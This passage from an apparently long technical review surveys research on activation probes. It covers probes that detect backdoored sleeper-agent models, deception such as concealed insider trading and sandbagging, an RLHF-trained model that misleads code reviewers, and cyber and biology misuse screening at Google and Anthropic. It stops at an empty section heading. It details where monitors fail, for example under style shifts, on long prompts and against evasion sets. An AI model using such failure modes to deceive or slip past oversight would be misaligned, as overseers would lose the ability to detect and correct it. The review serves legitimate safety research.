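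A simpler method, which applied the Mahalanobis distance directly to Mistral 7B's activations, had an average AUROC of 0.871 over ten datasets. The AUROC was at least 0.988 on seven of them but only 0.568 on a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, and the method also did poorly on science questions and product reviews. In the science data, over 95% of the easy training questions had the answer "true" and over 95% of the hard test questions had the answer "false", so even Alice's test questions looked unusual.

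The new names rule out a detector that memorises particular words, but the model still had to sort them into two groups, as fine-tuning had taught it to do. The detector probably responds to this sorting. Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, so he and Alice agree on some questions. The average AUROC was 0.866 on those questions and 0.856 on the ones where they disagree. If the detector tracked false answers, it should have done much better when they disagree.

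EleutherAI also tried a probe inspired by Anthropic's, trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements. Its AUROC was 0.912 on questions about city populations but 0.408 on addition, and averaged 0.642. A general direction for falsehood did not reliably detect these models' errors, even though the models had been trained to make them in response to a clear trigger.

### The same probe on other backdoors

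Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tested a version of Anthropic's probe on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model several backdoors, including ones that made it comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, or misjudge the sentiment of a text. They derived the probe's direction from 50 yes-or-no questions. For each backdoor, they compared 100 triggered prompts with the same prompts with the trigger removed.

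The results were far below Anthropic's. Average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 across models. Individual results ranged from 0.106 to 0.849, and 11 of the 37 were below 0.5. With 100 prompts per class, the standard error is at most about 0.05, so the lowest scores are too far below 0.5 to be noise.

Some of the low scores may be expected. In the password-locked models, the trigger restores normal behaviour, so a probe for misbehaviour should rank the triggered prompts lower. The AUROC of 0.106 seems to come from such a model. But the sentiment backdoor in the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, also scored only 0.256. Even if a researcher reversed the direction for each backdoor after seeing the results, the highest AUROC would be 0.894.

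Inserted backdoors therefore do not always produce a strong signal along this kind of direction. The difference may come from the models or the training. Mahmoud and colleagues fine-tuned relatively few parameters for a single pass through the data. The sleeper agent in Anthropic's main experiments was trained on answers that a model produced by reasoning about a hidden goal, with the reasoning removed. Neither study varied these factors separately.

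Mahmoud and colleagues had more success with a sparse autoencoder. They compared each backdoored model with its clean version on the same triggered prompts and looked for the features whose activity changed most. Five features recurred across different backdoors in Qwen3-8B. Suppressing them often stopped the bad behaviour, and amplifying them could cause it without a trigger. The researchers suggest these features represent a switch between modes of behaviour, rather than a particular trigger or misalignment in general.

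If so, the switch may depend on how the backdoor was inserted. For the sentiment backdoor in Qwen3-8B, the best single feature had an AUROC of 0.846 when the backdoor was inserted by fine-tuning, but only 0.523 when it was inserted by editing the weights directly. Every other detector reported for the edited backdoor was also near chance. This is one behaviour in one model, and some overlap remained, since suppressing one of the shared features still reduced the edited backdoor's success by 42%.

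The shared features also failed on a subtler kind of backdoor. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on data that paired the year 2027 with content about Israel, and the model began to favour Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The shared features neither responded strongly to these prompts nor reliably controlled the behaviour, but features specific to Hebrew and Israel did control it. The researchers had still planned the association, but the model's behaviour went beyond its training examples.

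### Misbehaviour that nobody inserted

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested a similar probe on a model that had learned to mislead people as a side effect of ordinary training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people approve of. For programming, the researchers imitated a hurried human reviewer by rewarding a 7-billion-parameter model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem.

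The training made the model more persuasive but hardly more accurate. Experienced programmers, given ten minutes to check each program, accepted 29.6% of the incorrect programs the model wrote before the training and 47.9% of those it wrote afterwards. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and its incorrect ones could pass all the tests a reviewer wrote.

Wen and colleagues replaced Anthropic's single direction with a small neural network and searched over layers and training settings. They reported the best result of the search, which favours the probe. The probe still worked well on a sleeper agent but was not much better than chance on the model trained with RLHF. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues cite this result in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* when they suggest that the sleeper agents may be too simplistic to stand in for real deception.

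The two tests measure different things, so the contrast between them is only suggestive. Anthropic's probe scored prompts before the model wrote anything, and the label was whether the prompt would trigger the backdoor. Wen and colleagues scored finished programs, labeled by whether they were correct. A model can write a faulty program without representing the fault anywhere. RLHF may have taught the model to write code whose errors are hard to spot without teaching it to represent which programs contain errors.

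Two more measurements would help to interpret the failure. A probe trained directly on correct and incorrect programs would show whether the activations contain information about correctness. Running the same probe on the model before RLHF would show whether RLHF changed anything the probe could detect. If neither probe beat chance, the result would be little evidence about deception.

In a forum reply to the study by Wen and colleagues, an Anthropic researcher called the sleeper-agent result "a single datapoint" about particular models, not an argument that probing works in general. The original post had also left open whether such probes would work on models that became deceptive naturally.

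The models in *Conditional misalignment* could provide a closer comparison. Like sleeper agents, they behave normally in most contexts and badly in a few, but they learned this incidentally from their training data. Researchers could build a direction from the same yes-or-no questions and use it to score prompts with and without the triggering context, before the model answers. This would apply the design of Anthropic's test to models in which nobody deliberately inserted a backdoor.

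## Probes for deception under changes of data

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues doubted that sleeper agents could stand in for real deception, so they tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model without a backdoor. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published the study in February 2025. The probes separated deceptive answers from honest ones almost perfectly, even in situations unlike the training data. In later studies that changed the style, source or visible text of the data, the AUROC of similar probes often fell to chance or below. The meaning of these drops depends on what counted as a deceptive answer in each dataset.

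### The original probes

The study used two training sets. In the first, which Natarajan, Jain and colleagues describe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the model processes the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The label is the instruction, and a logistic regression learns to predict it from the activations. Their version excludes the last five tokens, so the regression uses the activations on "The blue whale is the", before the model reaches the word that makes the statement true or false. The second training set consists of short role-playing scenarios in which the model has an opportunity to lie.

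The tests included insider trading and sandbagging. In the insider trading test, the model plays a trader who has used inside information and must decide whether to admit it in a report. If it hides this, it receives a follow-up request to confirm that it used none. In the sandbagging test, the model has instructions to underperform on some tasks and behave normally on others. Natarajan and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.96 on such tests, and Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, cites a score of 0.999.

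The probes also fired on some completely honest answers. Natarajan and colleagues cite later work by Parrack and colleagues that found such probes often flag fiction and role-play. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did not consider the probes robust enough to be a defence on their own, according to *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026).

Similar probes on smaller models did much worse. When Natarajan and colleagues trained the instruction probe on Gemma 2 9B, its AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 over ten datasets, with 0.518 on sandbagging. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026), a probe trained on the role-playing set with Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.706 on the trader's reports, 0.874 on the follow-up questions and 0.606 on sandbagging. These scores cover only the clearer cases, because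 the researchers dropped the roughly 38% of answers that GPT-4o had labelled ambiguous, which a monitor in use can't do.

### What the label rests on

A developer usually wants to know when a model gives an answer that contradicts its own knowledge in order to mislead someone. Few datasets label exactly that. These cases show how the possible criteria come apart:

| Answer | Told to deceive? | False? | Contradicts the model's knowledge? |
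|---|---|---|---|
| Lie on instruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Failed lie on instruction | Yes | No | No |
| True answer by a spokesperson under pressure to protect a company | Partly | No | No |
| Lie by a character in a story | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sincere error | No | Yes | No |
| Unprompted lie to hide insider trading | No | Yes | Yes |

If the training data contain only instructed lies and ordinary honest answers, all three criteria agree, and a probe can rely on any of them. The probe may separate instructed lies from honest answers simply because the model has processed different instructions. It may separate role-play because the model is writing in character, and sincere errors because the questions were hard or unfamiliar. A probe could detect all of these cases perfectly and still miss the unprompted lie in the last row.

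Kumar gave four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, 1,000 factual questions, once with a system prompt asking for an honest answer and once with one asking for a deliberately false answer. Probes on the last token of the answer separated the two conditions with AUROCs of at least 0.998, even though the models often failed to lie. In the 27B model, 38% of the answers labelled "deceptive" contained the correct answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.998 for these questions and 1.000 for those where the model did lie. The probe therefore responded to the instruction to lie, or to an intention to follow it, rather than to the falsehood of the answer. Kumar considers the instruction the more likely explanation.

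The check for successful lies only searched for the expected answer as a string of text, so it put some answers in the wrong group. When one model answered that *South Pacific* was set in World War II, for example, the check counted this as a lie because the expected string was "WWII". These mistakes can't explain the result, because almost every answer in both groups scored above almost every honest one.

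Kumar also tested whether the probes detected uncertainty. He estimated how spread out the model's next-token predictions were at the probe's layer and removed the part of the activations that varied with this measure. AUROC fell by at most 0.004 across four models and three datasets, so the probes did not rely mainly on this kind of uncertainty.

The spokesperson in the table comes from an example by Natarajan and colleagues. The prompt told the model to protect Boeing's reputation, even by omitting information, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe trained with instructions about overt lies classified it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may treat the truth as deceptive when a role calls for a lie. The standard probe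 may also have reacted to the pressure in the prompt, which was present regardless of the model's answer.

### Changes of style

Kumar next added a style to the instructions, such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate." He tried eight styles, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each, and applied the probes without retraining them. The average AUROC fell to 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for 4B, 0.609 for 12B and 0.485 for 27B. He proposed that the probes had relied on stylistic side effects of the original instructions, and that larger models lose these cues because they follow the new style more faithfully.

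To test whether varied training data would help, he added answers in four of the styles to the training set and tested on the other four: Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic. The averages for those four styles are as follows:

| Probe | 4B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training data, first experiment | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Plain training data, second experiment | 0.916 | 0.921 |
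| Style-varied training data, second experiment | 0.979 | 0.983 |

In the table, only 0.062 of the 27B model's 0.498 rise in AUROC came from the varied data. The rest appeared before any styled answers entered the training set. This counts against Kumar's conclusion that the collapse was an artefact of narrow training data. Kumar explains that the second experiment used layer 34 instead of layer 27, which took the plain probe from 0.441 to 1.000 on childlike answers. That explanation does not cover the 4B model, whose plain probe also improved between the experiments.

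Every layer past the first 30% of each model had an AUROC above 0.996 on plain answers, so layers 27 and 34 looked equally good on the clean test data. The choice between them may still have affected whether the probe kept working when the style of the answers changed.

The stylistic explanation has another weakness. Judging by the gaps Kumar reports between the probes and a text-only classifier, the classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.56 on the original data. It should have done better if lying had noticeably changed the models' vocabulary. The text may still contain a cue too subtle for word counts to detect, but the probes more likely picked up the instruction itself, which the model carries forward to the last token.

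Varying the style doesn't remove the instruction as a cue. In every style, the prompt began with either "Answer honestly" or "Deliberately give a false answer", so a probe that detected these instructions would also work on unseen styles. The training and test data differed in style but not in instructions, so the result shows that the probe no longer depends on a particular style but leaves open whether it detects deception. A harder test would hold out different wordings of the instruction, and an even harder one would use lies that no instruction requested.

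### When the text gives the answer away

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) measures how much probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias depend on text that reveals the behaviour. This text may be a system prompt that requests the behaviour or reasoning in which the model describes it. Filtering out this text lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points on a 100-point scale. People routinely apply the same filter when they evaluate monitors that use only a model's output.

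Filtering cannot fully remove information about the label when the label comes from an instruction. A probe such as Kumar's, which uses only the last token of the answer, can still detect the instruction because the model's activations at that token carry information about it. Deleting the instruction from the model's input would remove this information, but then nothing would prompt the model to lie.

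The study avoids this problem by training models to show the behaviour without putting it into words. Probes on these models had an AUROC of 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 for sandbagging, down from 0.89. The sandbagging probe was no better than chance when the text did not reveal the behaviour. Both the models and the text differ between the two tests, so fine-tuning may account for part of the gap.

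Whether such text counts as leakage depends on how the developer will use the probe. If a monitor can always read the model's reasoning, it may as well use it, though a text classifier could then probably do the same job. A probe is most valuable when the model conceals its behaviour, and an AUROC of 0.89 on text that reveals the behaviour is little evidence of how well the probe would work in that case.

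### Comparing two fine-tuned models

Researchers can also produce false answers by training a model to give them instead of instructing it to. For *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) made two copies of each of five open models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, then fine-tuned one copy on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The probe had to tell the two copies' activations apart. A copy trained on wrong answers may no longer represent the right answer, which would make its errors sincere. Zolfaghari does not claim to have studied strategic deception.

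In four of the five models, the probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 by the third layer. Zolfaghari ran an unusually thorough set of controls:

| Control | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 0.495–0.500 |
| Answer length as the only predictor | 0.487–0.522 |
| Variety of vocabulary as the only predictor | 0.577–0.591 |
| Classes matched by answer length | Fell by at most 0.003 |
| Splits grouped by question | Fell by at most 0.019 |
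| Models before fine-tuning | About 0.72–0.84 |
| Two copies fine-tuned on data unrelated to honesty | About 0.99–1.00 |

Each question has a correct and a wrong answer, but keeping the two on the same side of the train-test split made little difference. Zolfaghari found a more serious leak in the comparison of unrelated copies. Averaging activations over short answers sometimes produced identical or nearly identical vectors, and a random split put some of them in both the training and test sets. She therefore kept near-duplicates in the same set, and the table gives the corrected results.

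The last row undermines the main result. The two unrelated copies differed only in which random subset of the data they were trained on, yet a probe separated them almost perfectly from the first layer onwards. Fine-tuning changes the activations in ways that identify each copy, and in the main experiment these differences coincide with the label. Shuffling the labels can't expose this confound, and neither can grouping by question, because both copies still appear in both the training and test sets.

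The probe's success on new questions doesn't rule out a fingerprint either. It kept an AUROC of at least 0.993 on MMLU questions for four of the five models, but the activations still came from the same two copies.

Zolfaghari argues that the fingerprint and the honesty signal are largely separate, because their directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.016 to 0.048. But she measured the two on different pairs of copies. If every fine-tuning run leaves a different fingerprint, the directions for two pairs would be nearly perpendicular even if both contained nothing but fingerprints. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012.

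Paraphrasing the questions lowered the AUROC to between 0.52 and 0.59. Zolfaghari takes this as a sign that the probe depended on surface wording. However, she had lost the original computing environment, so the fine-tuned copies in this test may have been configured differently from the original ones. New copies would have new fingerprints, so the drop may have come from the new models rather than the new wording.

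Splitting the data by model would resolve this. A researcher would fine-tune, for example, ten copies on correct answers and ten on wrong ones, train the probe on some of the copies, and test it on the others. Features peculiar to one copy could not help the probe classify the held-out copies.

### One probe or several

When a deception probe fails on new data, it may have learned the wrong feature, or deception may have no single feature to learn. Better training could produce a general probe in the first case, but in the second, developers need a separate probe for each kind of deception.

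Kumar's transfer tests look like evidence for the second view. Besides the instructed lies, he used role-played deception and a set in which the model's answer contradicts its estimated belief. The AUROCs for the 27B model were as follows:

| Trained on | Instructed lies | Role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
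| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Every probe scored perfectly on its own dataset, and most scored at or below chance on the others. Kumar concludes that deception types occupy different regions of the activations and that no universal probe is possible.

Failed transfer shows what a particular probe learned, but it does not show that the datasets lack a shared feature for deception. Suppose a feature x is 1 for deceptive answers and −1 for honest ones in two datasets. A second feature z is 2 for deceptive answers and −2 for honest ones in the first dataset, and the reverse in the second. As in the earlier calculation with a confound, a probe trained on the first dataset with an L2 penalty scores answers in proportion to x + 2z. In the second dataset, x + 2z is −3 for deceptive answers and 3 for honest ones, so the AUROC is 0. Training on the second dataset and testing on the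 first also gives an AUROC of 0. A probe trained on equal amounts of both would find x, which separates deceptive from honest answers in each.

Kumar's other argument against a single direction is weaker. It relies on probes restricted to the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most, which scored only 0.61 to 0.80. Those scores show that deception is not the largest source of variation in the activations. An ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, given by its weights, and it scored at least 0.998.

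He also checked whether the choice of layer caused the poor transfer, by retraining each probe at the layer that worked best for the target dataset. The average for the 27B model barely changed, from 0.602 to 0.574. But the 0.602 is supposed to cover the same tests as the six transfer scores in the table above, which average 0.418. The check therefore needs repeating before it can rule out the choice of layer as the cause.

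Yoo and Skapars found direct evidence that the role-playing data contained features that carry over to other datasets, but that the ordinary probe relied on different ones. They took the 100 largest principal components of the role-playing data and searched for the few that helped a probe most on each target dataset. They still trained the probe only on role-playing answers. With about 15 components, the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the trader's reports and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging.

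This search used labels from the target datasets, which a developer would not have for an unknown kind of deception. Yoo and Skapars therefore asked a language model to describe each component from example answers and rate how general it seemed. With the 19 top-rated components, the probe reached 0.881 on the reports and 0.662 on sandbagging. One of these components contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details, which is a plausible general sign of deception, although honest people also deny things.

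The selected components are weaker evidence than the scores that a single probe can work for all three targets. Only five components helped on more than one target, and none helped on all three. The trader's reports and the follow-up questions had no components in common, although both come from the same scenario. Several sets of components may work about equally well, so the lack of overlap doesn't prove that the targets need different features. But the search found a good subspace for each target and none that was good for all three.

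Mahadik and Skapars chose their subspace in advance. They had Llama 3.2-3B answer questions as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and as honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each character, found the principal components of these averages and trained probes on the first three. These probes transferred better between most pairs of datasets than probes on the full activations did, though some did worse on the dataset they were trained on. Results for an 8B model were broadly similar. Some test sets were small, with as few as 40 answers for one deception dataset, so differences between individual pairs may be noise. A probe restricted to three numbers is less able to rely on the peculiarities of a dataset, but if those numbers measure how strongly the model is playing a character, the probe will still flag fiction.

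Natarajan and colleagues argue for using several probes. They wrote 57 pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, many of them for a specific kind of deception such as concealment, bluffing or lying under pressure. Their standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. The best single alternative, chosen on separate validation data, reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but this is an upper limit because they made those choices on the test data.

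They then checked how much of the gain came from selection. The specialised probe that did best on one half of a dataset also did best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. They also generated a test set for each of 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe ranked in the top three on eight of these sets, compared with an expected three if the 16 probes were ranked at random. Matching the probe to the type of deception is therefore better than choosing at random, but a developer who relied on it would often pick a poor probe.

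In another experiment, the researchers trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They infer that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. But probes that only detected the instructions would produce the same pattern, since the instructions define the label.

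Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, provide a test of both positions. Liars' Bench is a collection of lies that open models produced in different situations. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on simpler data and tested them on four of its datasets. A logistic regression two-thirds of the way through Mistral-Small-3.1-24B scored as follows:

| Test set | What counts as a lie | AUROC |
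|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | False claims about itself, on instruction | 0.84 |
| Gender Secret | Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | Wrong answers to questions in a harmful context | 0.31 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | Denying knowledge of a hazardous task | 0.13 |

On the last dataset, five kinds of probe at two depths scored between 0.12 and 0.19. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a safety-driven denial in the opposite way to a fabrication. A simpler possibility is that a denial of hazardous knowledge resembles a refusal, and that these probes score refusals as more honest than claims to know how to make a weapon. On Gemma-2-27B, with a broader mix of training lies, the scores were 0.35 to 0.54, so the strong reversal doesn't appear in every setting.

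A probe trained and tested on the last dataset reached 0.94 to 0.95 on Mistral, but it had the advantage of using activations from a follow-up question about whether the previous answer was deceptive. The result shows that the classes can be separated after such a question, but not that the activations from the original answer contain the same information.

These results suggest that more variety in the training data is not enough. Moustafa and colleagues added fabrications, exaggerations and omissions separately and then all together, and the full mixture was never the best choice. Kumar's varied styles did help, but every style used the same instruction to lie. Mixing types of lies is a harder problem because it changes what the label means. Moustafa and colleagues also split the mixture's 1,000 sampled examples among the types, and they did not test whether the differences were statistically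 significant.

The results only partly support using specialised probes. Omissions were the best additional training data for detecting denials of hazardous knowledge at both layers, which makes sense because both involve withholding something. For the Convincing Game, exaggeration worked best at the shallower layer and fabrication at the deeper one. For Gender Secret, adding none of the three worked best. A developer could not have predicted these choices from the names of the lie types.

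Running several probes at once increases false alarms. If each of ten probes raises false alarms on 1% of honest answers, and their errors are independent, about 9.6% of honest answers will set off at least one. Moustafa and colleagues propose a gate that sends each case to the right specialised probe, but the gate would have to identify the situation in data it was not trained on, and the probes themselves fail on such data.

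A fairer comparison would train a single probe on all but one of the deception datasets, as *Latent Undertow* did for harmful prompts. It would then test that probe on the remaining dataset against specialised probes chosen without that dataset's labels. The honest class should include failed lies, fiction and sincere errors. Otherwise the single probe could score higher by detecting instructions, or the specialised probes by detecting the scenarios they were built for.

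## Misuse probes in deployed systems

Google and Anthropic have built probes to screen requests to their commercial models. Almost every prompt these probes process is harmless, so a probe that looks nearly perfect in a test can still raise mostly false alarms. In published tests of the two companies' designs, error rates varied widely with prompt length and the choice of harmless examples.

### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

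Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 is malicious, and a probe catches every malicious prompt but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A million prompts would include 100 malicious ones and 999,900 harmless ones. The probe would raise 100 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be right. In a test with equal numbers of malicious and harmless prompts, 99% of the same probe's alarms would be right.

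In general, the share of correct alarms is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of prompts that are malicious, r is the probe's recall, and f is its false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts it flags. When attacks are rare, f matters far more than r. Halving the recall in the example lowers the share of correct alarms from 1% to 0.5%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% raises it to 50%.

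### Google's probes for cyber misuse

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes trained at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because defenders and ordinary programmers often make similar ones. The probes used activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini.

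The training set contained 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short benign prompts and only 41 multi-turn attacks, which become malicious over the course of a conversation. Each of the nine test sets was either all attacks or all benign. The four benign sets were ordinary short prompts, short security questions that resemble attacks, security conversations that never turn malicious, and long prompts full of code, which averaged over 900,000 tokens. The five attack sets were short prompts, conversations, long prompts and two collections designed to evade detection.

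| Classifier | Short benign flagged | Long benign flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
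| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

The weighted error combines all nine sets. It gives a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary benign prompts, 2 to false alarms on benign security questions and conversations, and 5 to missed attacks. Applying these weights to the average rate within each group reproduces the published totals. Because the weights apply to rates, not counts, a single missed attack can add more to the error than a single false alarm on an ordinary prompt, even though its weight is a tenth as large. If 1 prompt in 10,000 is malicious, one missed attack adds as much as about 1,000 such false alarms.

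The researchers selected the rolling-window probe for further study. At its error rates on short prompts, the probe would raise about 91 correct alarms and 7,000 false ones on a million prompts that included 100 attacks.

This probe missed 2.4% and 42.5% of the attacks in the two collections designed to evade detection, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7% and 20.7%. Another probe missed 0.8% and 3.9% but flagged 44% of the long benign prompts.

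### Why some designs failed on long prompts

The designs differ mainly in how they combine the scores of individual tokens. Suppose an attack takes up 50 tokens that each score 10, and every other token scores −1. A probe that averages over tokens flags the attack in a 200-token prompt, where the average score is 1.75, but misses it in a 900,000-token prompt, where the average is −0.999.

An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others. If each attack token gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary token, the attack has 98% of the total weight in the short prompt but still less than 1% in the long one, because the long prompt has so many more ordinary tokens.

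The MultiMax probe takes the highest token score along each of several learned directions and adds up these maximums. Extra tokens can't dilute a maximum, but they give a benign prompt more chances to produce a high score by accident. If each benign token had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the probe, independently of the others, a 200-token prompt would trigger it 0.02% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. A larger MultiMax probe missed none of the attacks in long prompts but flagged 82% of long benign prompts.

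The rolling-window probe computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so a single odd token has less influence but a short attack still stands out.

The attention probe may have failed partly because of its threshold, as with the laboratory probes for harmful prompts. It flagged 12.1% of the attacks in long prompts and none of the long benign prompts, which is compatible with any AUROC from 0.12 to 1.0. A lower threshold for long prompts might have helped. The rolling-window probe ranked the same prompts well, since its AUROC on them must be at least 0.96.

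A test without a shift in the data would not have revealed the difference. On a range of public classification tasks whose training and test data came from the same distribution, the attention probe did about as well as the rolling-window probe or slightly better.

Kramár and colleagues conclude that a good probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data. The probe learns from its training data which tokens to score highly, and its design determines how it combines those scores. A probe that has learned little about how an attack develops over a conversation will miss it however it combines the scores. Training the attention probe on long prompts cut its miss rate on them from 88% to 1.3%, but it still missed 29% of multi-turn attacks, and the training cost 22 times as much. This comparison is the main evidence that variety helps, since the researchers did not test what the 41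 multi-turn examples contributed.

### Consulting a language model only when the probe is uncertain

A cascade passes uncertain cases from one classifier to another that uses more compute. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for the probe's score. The system classifies a prompt as benign if its score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if it is above the upper one. A language model classifies the prompts that score in between.

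The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model, so a cascade's cost depends almost entirely on how many prompts reach the language model. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower test error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. If all prompts cost the same to check, Flash checked about 2% of them. The error was lowest when Flash checked about 8%, and rose when it checked more. The confidence intervals overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

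A cascade of a probe and a language-model classifier can outperform the classifier alone because the two make different mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that a probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe with the classifier also lowered the attack success rate more than averaging the two classifiers did.

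However, a cascade can't correct the probe's confident mistakes. An attack that scores well below the lower threshold never reaches the language model.

### Did the test data stay untouched?

Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold to minimise the weighted error on separate validation data. The benign validation prompts were unrelated to coding, while the short benign test prompts were all about coding, so each threshold had to work on different traffic from the kind used to set it. They also excluded 1,711 of their 2,147 long attack prompts to prevent leakage, because those prompts contained requests from the short training data.

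Each probe design was trained from 100 random starting points, or seeds, and the version with the lowest validation error was kept. This lowered the test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with the median seed. The choice of design mattered more, with median-seed errors of 6.4% for the averaged linear probe and about 2.5% for the best design. For the attention probe, the seed chosen on validation data had a test error of 3.5%, while the lowest test error among the 100 seeds was 1.8%. Reporting the lower figure would have made the probe look almost twice as good.

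No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, but the test data still influenced some decisions. The researchers varied the cascade's thresholds and plotted the results on the test data. They considered this acceptable because they varied only one parameter. They also chose which probe to focus on after comparing designs on the test sets. One probe design came from AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly revise programs, and its search used some long prompts that the main study reserved for testing. The researchers later retrained that probe on the final training data.

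They also changed the error measure once, raising the weight of a missed attack from 1 to 5 because the original weight led to thresholds that missed too many attacks. With the original weights, the rolling-window probe's error was 0.88% and Flash's was 1.32%. With the new weights, the probe's error was 2.64% and Flash's was 2.04%. The researchers published both sets of results, which show that the better classifier depends on how much a missed attack matters.

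### Biology terms that trigger false alarms

Some probes score a conversation continuously as the model writes its answer. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) found that these streaming probes often flag harmless biology discussions because a few prominent terms dominate the score. One example was a novelist asking whether some invented disease names sounded too much like real ones. Earlier training data already included many benign scientific conversations, so the researchers attributed the problem partly to how probes combine evidence.

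Their main comparison was with Cunningham and colleagues' probe, which averages scores over windows of 16 tokens so that a single token has less influence. However, its training gives most weight to the highest-scoring windows. For example, if one window scores 6 and 99 others score −2, weights proportional to e^score give the first window about 97% of the total weight.

He and colleagues changed the training to average the eight highest-scoring windows and penalise variation among window scores in benign conversations. In tests on biology conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC rose from 97.40% to 98.21%. The share of harmful conversations caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 35.55%, which appears to mean percentage points. A small gain in AUROC can therefore accompany a large gain in detection at the low false-positive rates that a deployed probe needs.

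To measure performance in this region, the researchers used a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale. Random scores get about 2%. The older probe scored 65.35%. Averaging the top eight windows raised this to 78.83%, and the variation penalty raised it to 82.15%.

The researchers intended the probe to require several independent pieces of evidence, but the gain may not come from that. Neighbouring windows overlap, so 16 of them can contain the same token. If that token scores 62 and all the others score −2, each of those windows averages 2. The top eight windows then also average 2, so a single token can still trigger the probe. The variation penalty addresses such spikes more directly, but it contributed only about a fifth of the gain.

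The scores also depended heavily on the test data. One test compared harmful conversations from people trying to break a model's safeguards with harmless conversations from ordinary chat logs. The other used biology conversations for both classes. On the narrower AUROC measure, a rolling-window probe based on Google's design scored 93.4% on the first test and 19.6% on the second. The new probe scored 96.0% and 68.3%.

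He and colleagues also wrote 448 clearly harmless prompts around alarming biological terms, such as crossword clues and translation requests. Every probe and a fine-tuned language model did worse on these than on the main biology tests. On the ordinary AUROC, the new probe beat the older one by only 1.53 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 2.66 on Qwen3-8B. The new probe still flagged requests for advice about a computer game in which players spread a virus.

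### False alarms in Anthropic's traffic

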